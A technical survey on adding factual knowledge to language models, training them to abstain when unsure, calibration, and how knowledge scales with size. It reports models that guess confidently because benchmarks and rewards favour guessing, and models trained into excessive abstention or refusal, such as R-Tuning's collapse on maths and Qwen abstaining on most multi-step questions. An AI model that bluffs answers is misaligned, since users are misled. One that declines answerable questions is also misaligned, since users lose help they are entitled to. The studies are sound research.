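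| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

Repeating each biography in the same wording did not help the model answer questions about it. A larger model trained on each one 1,350 times could complete the text almost perfectly, but it answered hardly any of the test questions correctly, whatever fine-tuning settings the researchers tried.

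They found the reason by training probes on the model's internal activations. When the model had seen only one biography per person, a probe could not identify the employer from the name alone. It could do so only just before the employer appeared in the text, after the model had read the birthday, birthplace and university. The model had tied the employer to everything that came before it, so it could not recall the employer when a question gave only the name. When the wording and order vary, the preceding text does not reliably predict the next fact, and the model ties each fact to the name instead.

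Mixing questions with the documents during pretraining, instead of saving them all for fine-tuning, also helps. When pretraining included questions about half of the people, a model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though it saw only one biography per person. A small model is good enough to do the rewriting, because it only needs to rephrase the text it is given.

The number of exposures matters as well as the variety. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to fill their storage capacity, and stored about half as much after 100. If a company handbook states each fact twice, 100 exposures would take 50 versions of the handbook and 1,000 would take 500. These counts come from models trained from scratch on as many facts as they could hold, so they are not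 a minimum for learning any one fact. A large pretrained model may have spare capacity.

Other text in the training mix can make each exposure less effective. When only one token in eight came from useful text, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about 20 times less knowledge. At 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage cut the 20-fold loss to twofold. A source's name at the top of each document may help in the same way.

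### Continued pretraining on rewritten sources

Continued pretraining trains the model further on new text, using the original next-token objective. Training directly on a small set of documents works badly, so developers now use a language model to turn them into a much larger and more varied set.

*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with seven fixed prompts. Each is an instruction to rewrite a passage in a different form, such as an explanation of its key concepts, a case study, a dialogue between two readers or a teacher's lesson, while sticking to the source. In a test on 200 Wikipedia passages, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the new text and was then trained on it. With five rewrites per passage, it correctly answered 58.2% of questions about the passages without having them in front of it, and with 27 rewrites it answered 70.7%.

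The researchers then generated up to 3,200 rewrites per passage. At large scale, their fixed prompts did better than a more elaborate method that trains the writing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it according to the learner's later accuracy. That method worked well for small amounts of text, but its output became repetitive as the amount grew. A team can therefore start with good prompts and a lot of text, and train the writing model only if that falls short.

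### Synthetic documents

Other methods write new documents around the links between facts. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used one called EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books that were obscure enough for GPT-4 to do poorly on questions about them. EntiGraph has two steps:

1. A language model lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document.
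2. For many pairs and triples from the list, it writes a text on how they relate to each other in that document.

This turned 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million. After continued pretraining on the result, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2% of four-option questions about the documents without access to them during the test, up from 39.5%. Training on the original documents lowered its score. Adding more plain paraphrases raised the score much more slowly.

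Synthetic documents contain no new facts, so it may seem odd that they help. Suppose one chapter links Ann to a shipping firm and another links the firm to a fraud. A model trained on the book may learn both links without connecting Ann to the fraud, but a synthetic text about Ann and the fraud states the connection outright. Yang, Band and colleagues model the share of links learned after $t$ synthetic texts as

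$$\text{Acc}(t)\approx p+C\left(1-\sum_k\mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of links that the source states directly and $C$ governs how many more can follow from them. The links fall into groups: $\mu(k)$ is the size of group $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that a new text supplies a given link in it. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then slowly, and levels off once the texts have covered everything that follows from the source. The formula fitted the measured scores well. It also implies that no amount of rewriting can fill a gap in the source.

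In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to study each document. For a history article, it might propose a timeline and then write one. They compared this with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, generating about 4 billion words for each method that used synthetic text. One test used hard questions answered in Wikipedia, and the other used questions about companies' financial filings.

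| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Source documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| No training, source document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

The version of Active Reading in the table knew what kind of test to expect. A version without that information scored 63.3% and 26.8%.

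The Wikipedia result may overstate how much the model learned. The base model's pretraining data probably included these articles, so some of the gain may be better recall of facts it already had. Putting the document in the prompt is also a weak baseline here, because the 8B base model is poor at using the text it is given. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, given the same documents, scored 90.6%. On the financial questions, many of which need calculation or other reasoning, even the small model did much better with the document in its prompt.

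When Lin and colleagues included 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text. The ordinary text helped restore the model's existing abilities, which the higher learning rate had damaged. This result seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that other text crowds out useful facts, but it is the better guide for anyone extending an existing model, because Lin and colleagues started from a pretrained one.

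They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens from 6 million articles. The resulting 8B model answered factual questions better than the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, but few organisations could afford to generate that many tokens.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Some developers combine continued pretraining with a preference loss. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, argue that a model often misses a rare fact because it favours a common answer. For example, a model that has read about many red shoes from one brand may say that another brand's shoes are red too. Their method, which uses no human feedback, collects the wrong answers the model gives most often for each kind of question. It then trains on the right answer with the ordinary next-token loss and adds a DPO loss that favours the right answer over a common wrong one.

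| Training of Qwen3-4B's base version | Accuracy on PopQA |
|---|---|
| None | 13.1% |
| DPO loss only | 9.7% |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0% |
| Both | 37.7% |

DPO alone made the model worse on this test, although every pair contained the right answer. It may have lowered the probability of the wrong answers without raising that of the right ones. In one example, the right answer began with a probability of about $10^{-33}$. The next-token loss directly raises the probability of such an answer. But DPO alone raised accuracy on a second set of facts from 20.7% to 33.8%, so its effect is hard to predict.

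Liu and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own questions and describe no separate test set, so these scores measure how well the model learned those questions. The method may not help with the same facts in other contexts. The model's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, also fell from 71.8% to 66.1%, although they report no noticeable decline in general ability. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it much further, to 4.0%. PretrainRL is a promising way to strengthen the next-token loss, but the evidence for rewriting documents is stronger.

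### Retrieval

Retrieval puts the facts in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. A typical system splits documents into short passages and builds a searchable index of them. When a question arrives, the system finds the most relevant passages, ranks them again with a more accurate model, and gives the best ones to the language model along with the question.

Yang, Band and colleagues tested this on the same 265 documents that they used for EntiGraph:

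| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B alone | 39.5% |
| With EntiGraph training | 56.2% |
| With retrieval | 60.4% |
| With both | 62.6% |
| GPT-4, given the right document | 86.1% |

Training produced about 80% as much improvement as retrieval but required 455 million tokens of synthetic text. Combining the two added a little more. Tang and colleagues likewise present their method as a complement to retrieval.

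The retrieval system found the right article for 99.6% of questions, so most of the remaining errors came from how Llama used the text. GPT-4's score suggests that a stronger model would have helped more than a better search. A team that uses retrieval can switch to a stronger model and keep its index, whereas a team that adds facts by training would have to repeat the training for each new model.

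The test made retrieval easy, since every question named the article and its author. Retrieval is harder when users describe a problem in their own words, or when the answer depends on facts scattered over many documents. Training on synthetic documents can help in these cases, because the model no longer has to find each fact before using it. Retrieval also makes every prompt longer, which raises the cost of each answer.

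### Which route suits which facts

For a few dozen facts, the simplest answer is to put them all in the prompt. Larger collections call for a choice:

| Facts to add | First choice | When to train as well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing facts, such as prices or news | Retrieval, because updating a document updates the answer | Rarely, since every change would need more training | Old documents left in the index |
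| Private documents | Retrieval that searches only what each user may see | If every user may see all the documents and questions often span several of them | A trained model may repeat private text to anyone |
| A stable specialist field, such as a branch of medicine | Continued pretraining on varied synthetic documents, with ordinary pretraining text mixed in | Training is the first choice here; add retrieval for exact figures and sources | Errors in the synthetic text, and loss of older facts |

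## Training a model to say when it does not know

Neither training nor retrieval can cover every question users ask, so a model also needs to say when it does not know the answer. Unlike tone or format, this behaviour has to match what each model knows.

### Why imitation is not enough

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman explained how fine-tuning can teach a model to guess. Suppose a fine-tuning dataset asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The model learned this in pretraining, so the example teaches it to state what it knows. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the film was missing from the pretraining text, this example teaches the model to produce a title without any basis, even though the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues later measured this kind of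 damage by fine-tuning a model on facts it did not know.

Examples of admitting ignorance carry the opposite risk. If a labeller writes "I don't know" for a question that the model could answer, the model learns to withhold facts it has stored. Labellers can't avoid these mistakes by being careful, because they don't know what the model has stored. Copying a stronger model's answers doesn't help either. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because they store less knowledge than ChatGPT.

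Demonstrations can still teach a model how to express doubt or challenge a false premise. Schulman recommended teaching it when to do so through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model based on its own answers. Answering usually earns a reward only if the model has the fact, so "I don't know" becomes the better choice when it doesn't. This method doesn't require anyone to list what the model knows, but the model must have some internal sign of whether it knows the answer. Schulman thought that models had one, at least for simple questions.

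Human preferences are a crude reward for training a model to admit when it does not know. A ranking records which answer a labeller preferred, but not how much worse a false answer is than an honest admission.

### A scoring rule for guesses

Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that sets this cost explicitly. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

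$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering has a positive expected score only when $p$ is greater than the threshold $t$. The table shows the expected score for three answers.

| Chance of being right | $t=0$ (no penalty) | $t=0.5$ (penalty 1) | $t=0.75$ (penalty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365, a random birthday | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

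With $t=0$, even a random birthday is worth guessing. With $t=0.75$, a model should answer if it is 80% sure and abstain if it is 60% sure. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for $t=0.75$, but their formula gives 3.)

Ordinary accuracy scores use $t=0$. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting doubt. The exception, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details. On such tests, a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because developers tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing.

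Reinforcement learning creates the same incentive to guess when it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Yang and colleagues used this reward to train recall, so a team that copies their method should check whether the model still says when it doesn't know. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because when the search finds no answer, a wrong guess still scores no lower than "I don't know".

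Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions. Evaluators could then check whether a model answers fewer questions, and makes fewer errors, as the threshold rises. The rule works best for short factual questions, because a longer answer, such as a biography with one wrong date among fifty true statements, doesn't fit neatly into right, wrong or "I don't know".

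### What happened to GPT-4's confidence

To follow a threshold, a model needs a reasonable estimate of its chance of being right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after post-training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. The base model was well calibrated, but the RLHF model's calibration was clearly worse.

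Some losses do not show in the exam average. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that the GPT-4 base model scored 3–5% higher than the released model on medical tests. It is unclear whether RLHF caused the loss of calibration, since OpenAI compared only the base model and the finished one. In experiments on other models, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration and that RLHF afterwards did little further damage.

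Later work suggests that preference training can contribute to overconfidence. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, preference training often makes the model favour A by much more than 70 to 30. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts too much probability on one option whether or not it is right.

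They measured the problem with expected calibration error. This groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its error is

$$0.6\times20+0.4\times5=14\text{ percentage points}$$

The preference-trained models that Xiao and colleagues tested had calibration errors of 14.2–20.1%. Further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions from a particular subject reduced these to 2.4–6.5%, while preserving or improving the models' other abilities. For models tuned further towards high accuracy, they added a loss term that pulls the model's confidence in each group of answers towards that group's actual accuracy. They argue that beyond a certain level of accuracy, a model cannot be perfectly calibrated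 without losing some accuracy.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still do no better than guessing, for example if it gives each of four options a 25% chance. These calibration figures also describe the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, which users seldom see. A model with well-calibrated probabilities may still state a guess as fact, so developers also need to train what it says.

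### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. A right answer earned 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1, which is the scoring rule with $t=0.5$. They compared this method with other training methods on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives average results when the models had no documents to consult.

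| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% |
| RL, abstaining scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| RL, abstaining scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

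After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models stopped abstaining and gave more wrong answers, as Schulman predicted. RL that scored abstaining as wrong produced the most right answers but nearly eliminated admissions of ignorance. RLHF did not reduce wrong answers for either model.

With the three-way reward, Llama abstained on an extra 33.7% of questions. Its wrong answers fell by 32.6 percentage points and its right answers by only 1.1. If it had abstained at random, its right answers would have fallen to about 19%. Llama had therefore learned to withhold mainly answers that were likely to be wrong.

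The training also helped when the models could use retrieved documents. On CRAG, Llama's right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its abstentions rose from 7.7% to 24.0%.

The same reward for abstaining can make a model more or less likely to abstain, because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group, subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. An abstention grouped with four wrong answers scores +2, so training makes it more likely, while an abstention grouped with four right answers scores −2, so training makes it less likely.

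Developers can adjust the model's caution by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is $a$, and right and wrong answers still earn 1 and −1, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama on CRAG, with documents supplied:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
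| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for not answering from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by about one point. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers by only 3.6 more points and right answers by 6.1. The higher setting makes sense only where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found, across several models and datasets, that this reward directly controls the trade-off.

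*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an admission of doubt, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could earn the full reward by admitting doubt every time, but the KL penalty discourages such a large change from the starting model.

The formula for the best policy shows how this can work. Right answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so training preserves the ratio between them while making wrong answers rarer. Take two questions, and suppose that training removes almost all the wrong answers:

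| | Right before | Abstained before | Wrong before | Right after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model knows | 90% | 1% | 9% | 99% | 1% |
| Question it does not know | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The model in that experiment abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and a moderate KL penalty preserved its accuracy. The method relies on the starting model already expressing uncertainty on roughly the right questions.

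### Can a model recognise its own ignorance?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that better incentives can't solve hallucination. In their account, a transformer, the design behind most language models, only continues patterns in text. It must always produce another token and has no way to check its output against the world. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether a statement is true. On this view, rewards can change how often a model guesses but can't enable it to tell when it doesn't know.

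One proposed solution is an outside checker called a Licensing Oracle, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail the check. It reportedly prevented all false answers in its developers' tests.

A model that must always produce text can still abstain, because "I don't know" is also text. It can't verify a fact by consulting its own parameters, but to abstain it needs only a signal that usually differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. The TruthRL results are good evidence of such a signal, since the models abstained mostly on questions they would have got wrong. The signal is imperfect, and Llama still answered 20.5% of questions wrongly. An outside checker is worth adding where errors would be serious, but it can confirm only facts covered by its own store.

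*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that grading that rewards guessing adds more. Kalai and colleagues disagree that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a system could avoid it entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be far less useful than a language model. For a general assistant, the practical aim is to reduce false answers without losing too many true ones.

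### When a model becomes too cautious

Wei and colleagues tested several methods, including R-Tuning, which trains a model to imitate admissions of ignorance. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the reference answer to "I don't know" if none was right. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on both the changed and the ordinary reference answers.

The labels matched what the model knew, but the model learned to abstain far too often. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%, and it abstained on 91.3% of the problems. This is the false modesty that Schulman described. The model trained with the three-way reward got 84.6% right and abstained on only 2.7%, although it too had trained on factual questions and not maths.

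Rewards can also make a model too cautious. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, Qwen's abstentions rose from 15.4% to 91.1% after training with the three-way reward. Its wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 7.9% to 3.6%. Under the scoring rule, this is a large improvement. A user who can easily check the answers may prefer the original model, which gave more than twice as many right ones.

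*KARL* (2026) calls the extreme case abstention collapse and traces it to the way GRPO compares answers. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO always favours the abstentions. If the model gets a question right one time in five, about a third of groups of five answers will contain no right answer, and training will make any abstentions in those groups more likely, even though the model sometimes knows the answer.

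Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't fix this. With four wrong answers at −1 and one abstention at −0.5, the group's average is −0.9 and its standard deviation is 0.2. The abstention is two standard deviations above the average, so it still gets +2, as it did with a reward of 0. The size of the reward matters only in groups that also contain a right answer.

*KARL* therefore proposes a reward that changes with what the model knows. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that adjusts the credit for abstaining according to how the model's sampled answers to a question compare. This method had a modest advantage over the fixed three-way reward, beating it on 17 of 31 datasets while preserving accuracy.

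Deciding in advance what the model doesn't know seems to work less well. Wei and colleagues labelled questions as unknown if the model had failed them in all 256 samples, and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on them. Llama's score on CRAG, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 32.7 with this change and 37.2 without it. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the model changed during training.

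A test for excessive caution should include questions that the model answered reliably before training and some tasks unlike the training data. If the model now declines to answer those questions, it has become less useful in a way that a lower error rate can hide.

### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an admission of ignorance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark that does. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind it, reports three measures:

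- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions together.
- The index gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100.

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports results from the period of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, models that newer ones have since replaced. Only five models scored above zero on the index. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 13, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 10 and Grok 4 with 1.

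Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly. Of the other 46%, it answered 88% wrongly, which is its hallucination rate, and abstained on the rest. Wrong answers therefore made up about 40% of the whole test, and abstentions about 6%. Its index of 13 is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, allowing for rounding. About 43% of the answers it gave were wrong.

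The hallucination rate measures how a model handles the questions it can't answer, so it can be high even when users rarely see errors. A model that gets 95% of questions right and guesses wrongly on the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%, but only one answer in 20 is wrong. The index can mislead too, because a model that gets 13% right and abstains on everything else also scores 13. Anyone choosing a model should look at the right, wrong and abstained shares together.

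Studies also define the hallucination rate differently. Wei and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. Their training reduced the average rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, from 78% to 30% for Llama and from 79% to 16% for Qwen.

### Does a larger model guess less?

Larger models usually know more facts, but that alone doesn't lower the hallucination rate, which covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. A larger model can still guess on all of those. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* notes that the most accurate models often lost much of their advantage on the index because they hallucinated so often.

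Kalai and colleagues also dispute that avoiding hallucination requires a large model. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in that language, while a model that knows some Māori has the harder task of judging whether it knows enough to answer.

Artificial Analysis plots its index against the total parameters of open-weight models. The index is a poor way to tell whether size affects how readily a model guesses, because it rises with accuracy even if guessing stays the same. It is better to compare hallucination rates across sizes, ideally within one family of models that had the same post-training.

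The TruthRL experiments give more direct evidence that training matters. Hallucination rates fell by 48 percentage points for Llama and 64 for Qwen, though neither model gained any parameters. For a developer whose model guesses too readily, changing the reward is therefore a better first step than paying for a larger model.

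## Choosing between a larger model and behaviour tuning

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on a larger model or on tuning a smaller one. The best-known evidence on this choice comes from InstructGPT, for which OpenAI tuned GPT-3 at three sizes. Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest tuned version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. The result held even when the large model had a prompt that made it better at following instructions.

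Tuning also took little computation. The table gives the amounts for the 175B model in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at $10^{15}$ operations a second.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make a model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. They wrote that aligning existing models was, for the time being, more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks of OpenAI's customers.

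An average preference can hide a complete failure on facts. About 57% of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only 12% were open questions, which a model has to answer from its stored facts. If the small model lost every comparison on open questions but won 65% of the rest, it would still win 57% overall. There is a hint of this weakness in the results for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The larger InstructGPT models gave more truthful and informative answers than GPT-3, but the 1.3B version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

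The comparison also leaves out the best option, tuning the 175B model. OpenAI used 65 petaflop/s-days of compute to do this, and labellers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 85% of the time.

### Tuning and size together

An earlier OpenAI experiment was a fairer comparison because the larger model had also been trained on the task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with summaries by the posts' writers. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3B model trained with human feedback 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the writers' summaries, 43% of the time.

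Some of this advantage came from length, since the feedback models wrote longer summaries. In the 6.7B models, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. Size also helped, as the 6.7B feedback model clearly beat the 1.3B one. But the models were given the posts they summarised, so the experiment was a weak test of stored facts.

Bai and colleagues tested whether RLHF weakens a model's other abilities by running seven benchmarks on models of different sizes, before and after training. Small models got worse. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and stayed about level when it did. Worked examples show a model what the task is, so the large models had probably learned to do the task without them. TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, was the only benchmark on which the large models did not improve.

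These are 2022 models, and the size at which a loss turns into a gain probably depends on how the models are trained. Bai and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about large models from small ones.

### What extra parameters hold

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts a model can store by training small models on made-up biographies. They worked out the fewest bits that could hold the facts at the accuracy each model reached, then divided by the number of parameters. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

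A birth date in the data has 67,200 possible values, so it takes about 16 bits to encode. Birthplace, university, degree subject and employer together take another 31, so a biography takes about 47 bits, not counting the name.

| | 1.3B model | 175B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 2.6 billion bits | 350 billion bits |
| The same in biographies | 56 million | 7.5 billion |
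| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 4.7 billion bits | 630 billion bits |

The last row uses a later estimate. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the model and the method, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to size. The ratio between the two columns, about 135, is therefore more reliable than the individual entries.

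Preference tuning adjusts the parameters a model already has, so it can't close a gap of that size. Real models also store far fewer facts than the limits in the table, because they use much of their capacity for language and skills, and because many facts appear fewer than 100 times in their training data.

### How accuracy rises with size

A buyer can't tell from a figure in bits how many more questions a larger model will answer. Li (2026) estimated this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, using 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out by reasoning. Many are about when an institution was founded. For others, the model is given a computer scientist's name and must provide the person's research field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper.

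Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each, using six "landmark" models that ranged from a very small one to a leading commercial one. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none of them did. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right but a larger one got wrong, since their answers were probably ambiguous.

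Li then fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 24+15.9\,\log_{10}N$$

Accuracy is in per cent and $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The 24 is worked back from Li's published estimates. Model size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores ($R^2=0.91$). The line predicts 26% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 60% for one with 175 billion, a difference of 34 points.

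Storage grows in proportion to size but accuracy grows only with its logarithm, because facts differ so much in how often people write about them. A model learns the common ones first, and each further tenfold increase in size takes it one stretch deeper into the rare ones. The benefit therefore depends on how obscure the questions are:

| Tier | First landmark to answer correctly | Gain from a tenfold larger model (points) |
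|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5, 7B | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen3, 32B | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen3, 235B | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1T | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

A larger model helps most with moderately obscure facts, because nearly every model knows the best-known facts and even the largest open models know few of the most obscure ones.

For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number of active parameters, which are those that process a given token ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41). That makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts. But Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, point out that the models in the sample had similar numbers of active parameters, which lowers the $R^2$ for active parameters, so the difference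 may be smaller than it looks. When they compared errors in predicting a model's size, active parameters did only about 13% worse than total parameters.

A more expensive model doesn't always contain more facts. Li compared four "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models with their standard versions, and three of the Pro versions scored only about one point higher. Switching on reasoning added 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs, about as much as making a model 1.4 times larger. The effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.

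### How far to trust the estimates

Li's line gives only a rough estimate for any single model. When Li used it to estimate a model's size from its score, the 90% error band ran from about a third to three times the estimate.

Refusals also hide what a model knows, because the scoring counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. The older model refused 15% of fifth-tier questions and the newer one refused 85%. Sonnet 4 may well have known as much as its predecessor. A buyer comparing two models' factual accuracy should check how often each declines to answer.

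Sturb and LawrenceC found more serious faults in the first version of the study. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the code raised small models' scores by replacing negative tier scores with zero. Correcting both faults cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from about 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism, explained that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and later revised the study. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates for closed models are therefore of little use to a buyer, but the trend across open models is more reliable because their sizes are known.

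### Skills fit into smaller models over time, but facts do not

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes a trend that seems to favour small models. It defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), density doubled about every 3.3 months in a fit to 29 open base models. At that rate, a new model could match a model ten times its size from 11 months earlier.

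Li tested whether this applies to facts, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If it did, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. This is no clear gain, and the interval rules out anything much above 4 points a year. The result held each time Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn it, which they did by allowing for differences between developers and model families, leaving out the landmarks and changing the scoring.

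Li also collected developers' published scores on standard tests and estimated how fast they rose among models of the same size:

| Test | What it mainly needs | Gain per month at fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning and knowledge | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Knowledge and some reasoning | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Rare facts | 0.03 |

The SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, but it agrees with Li's own test.

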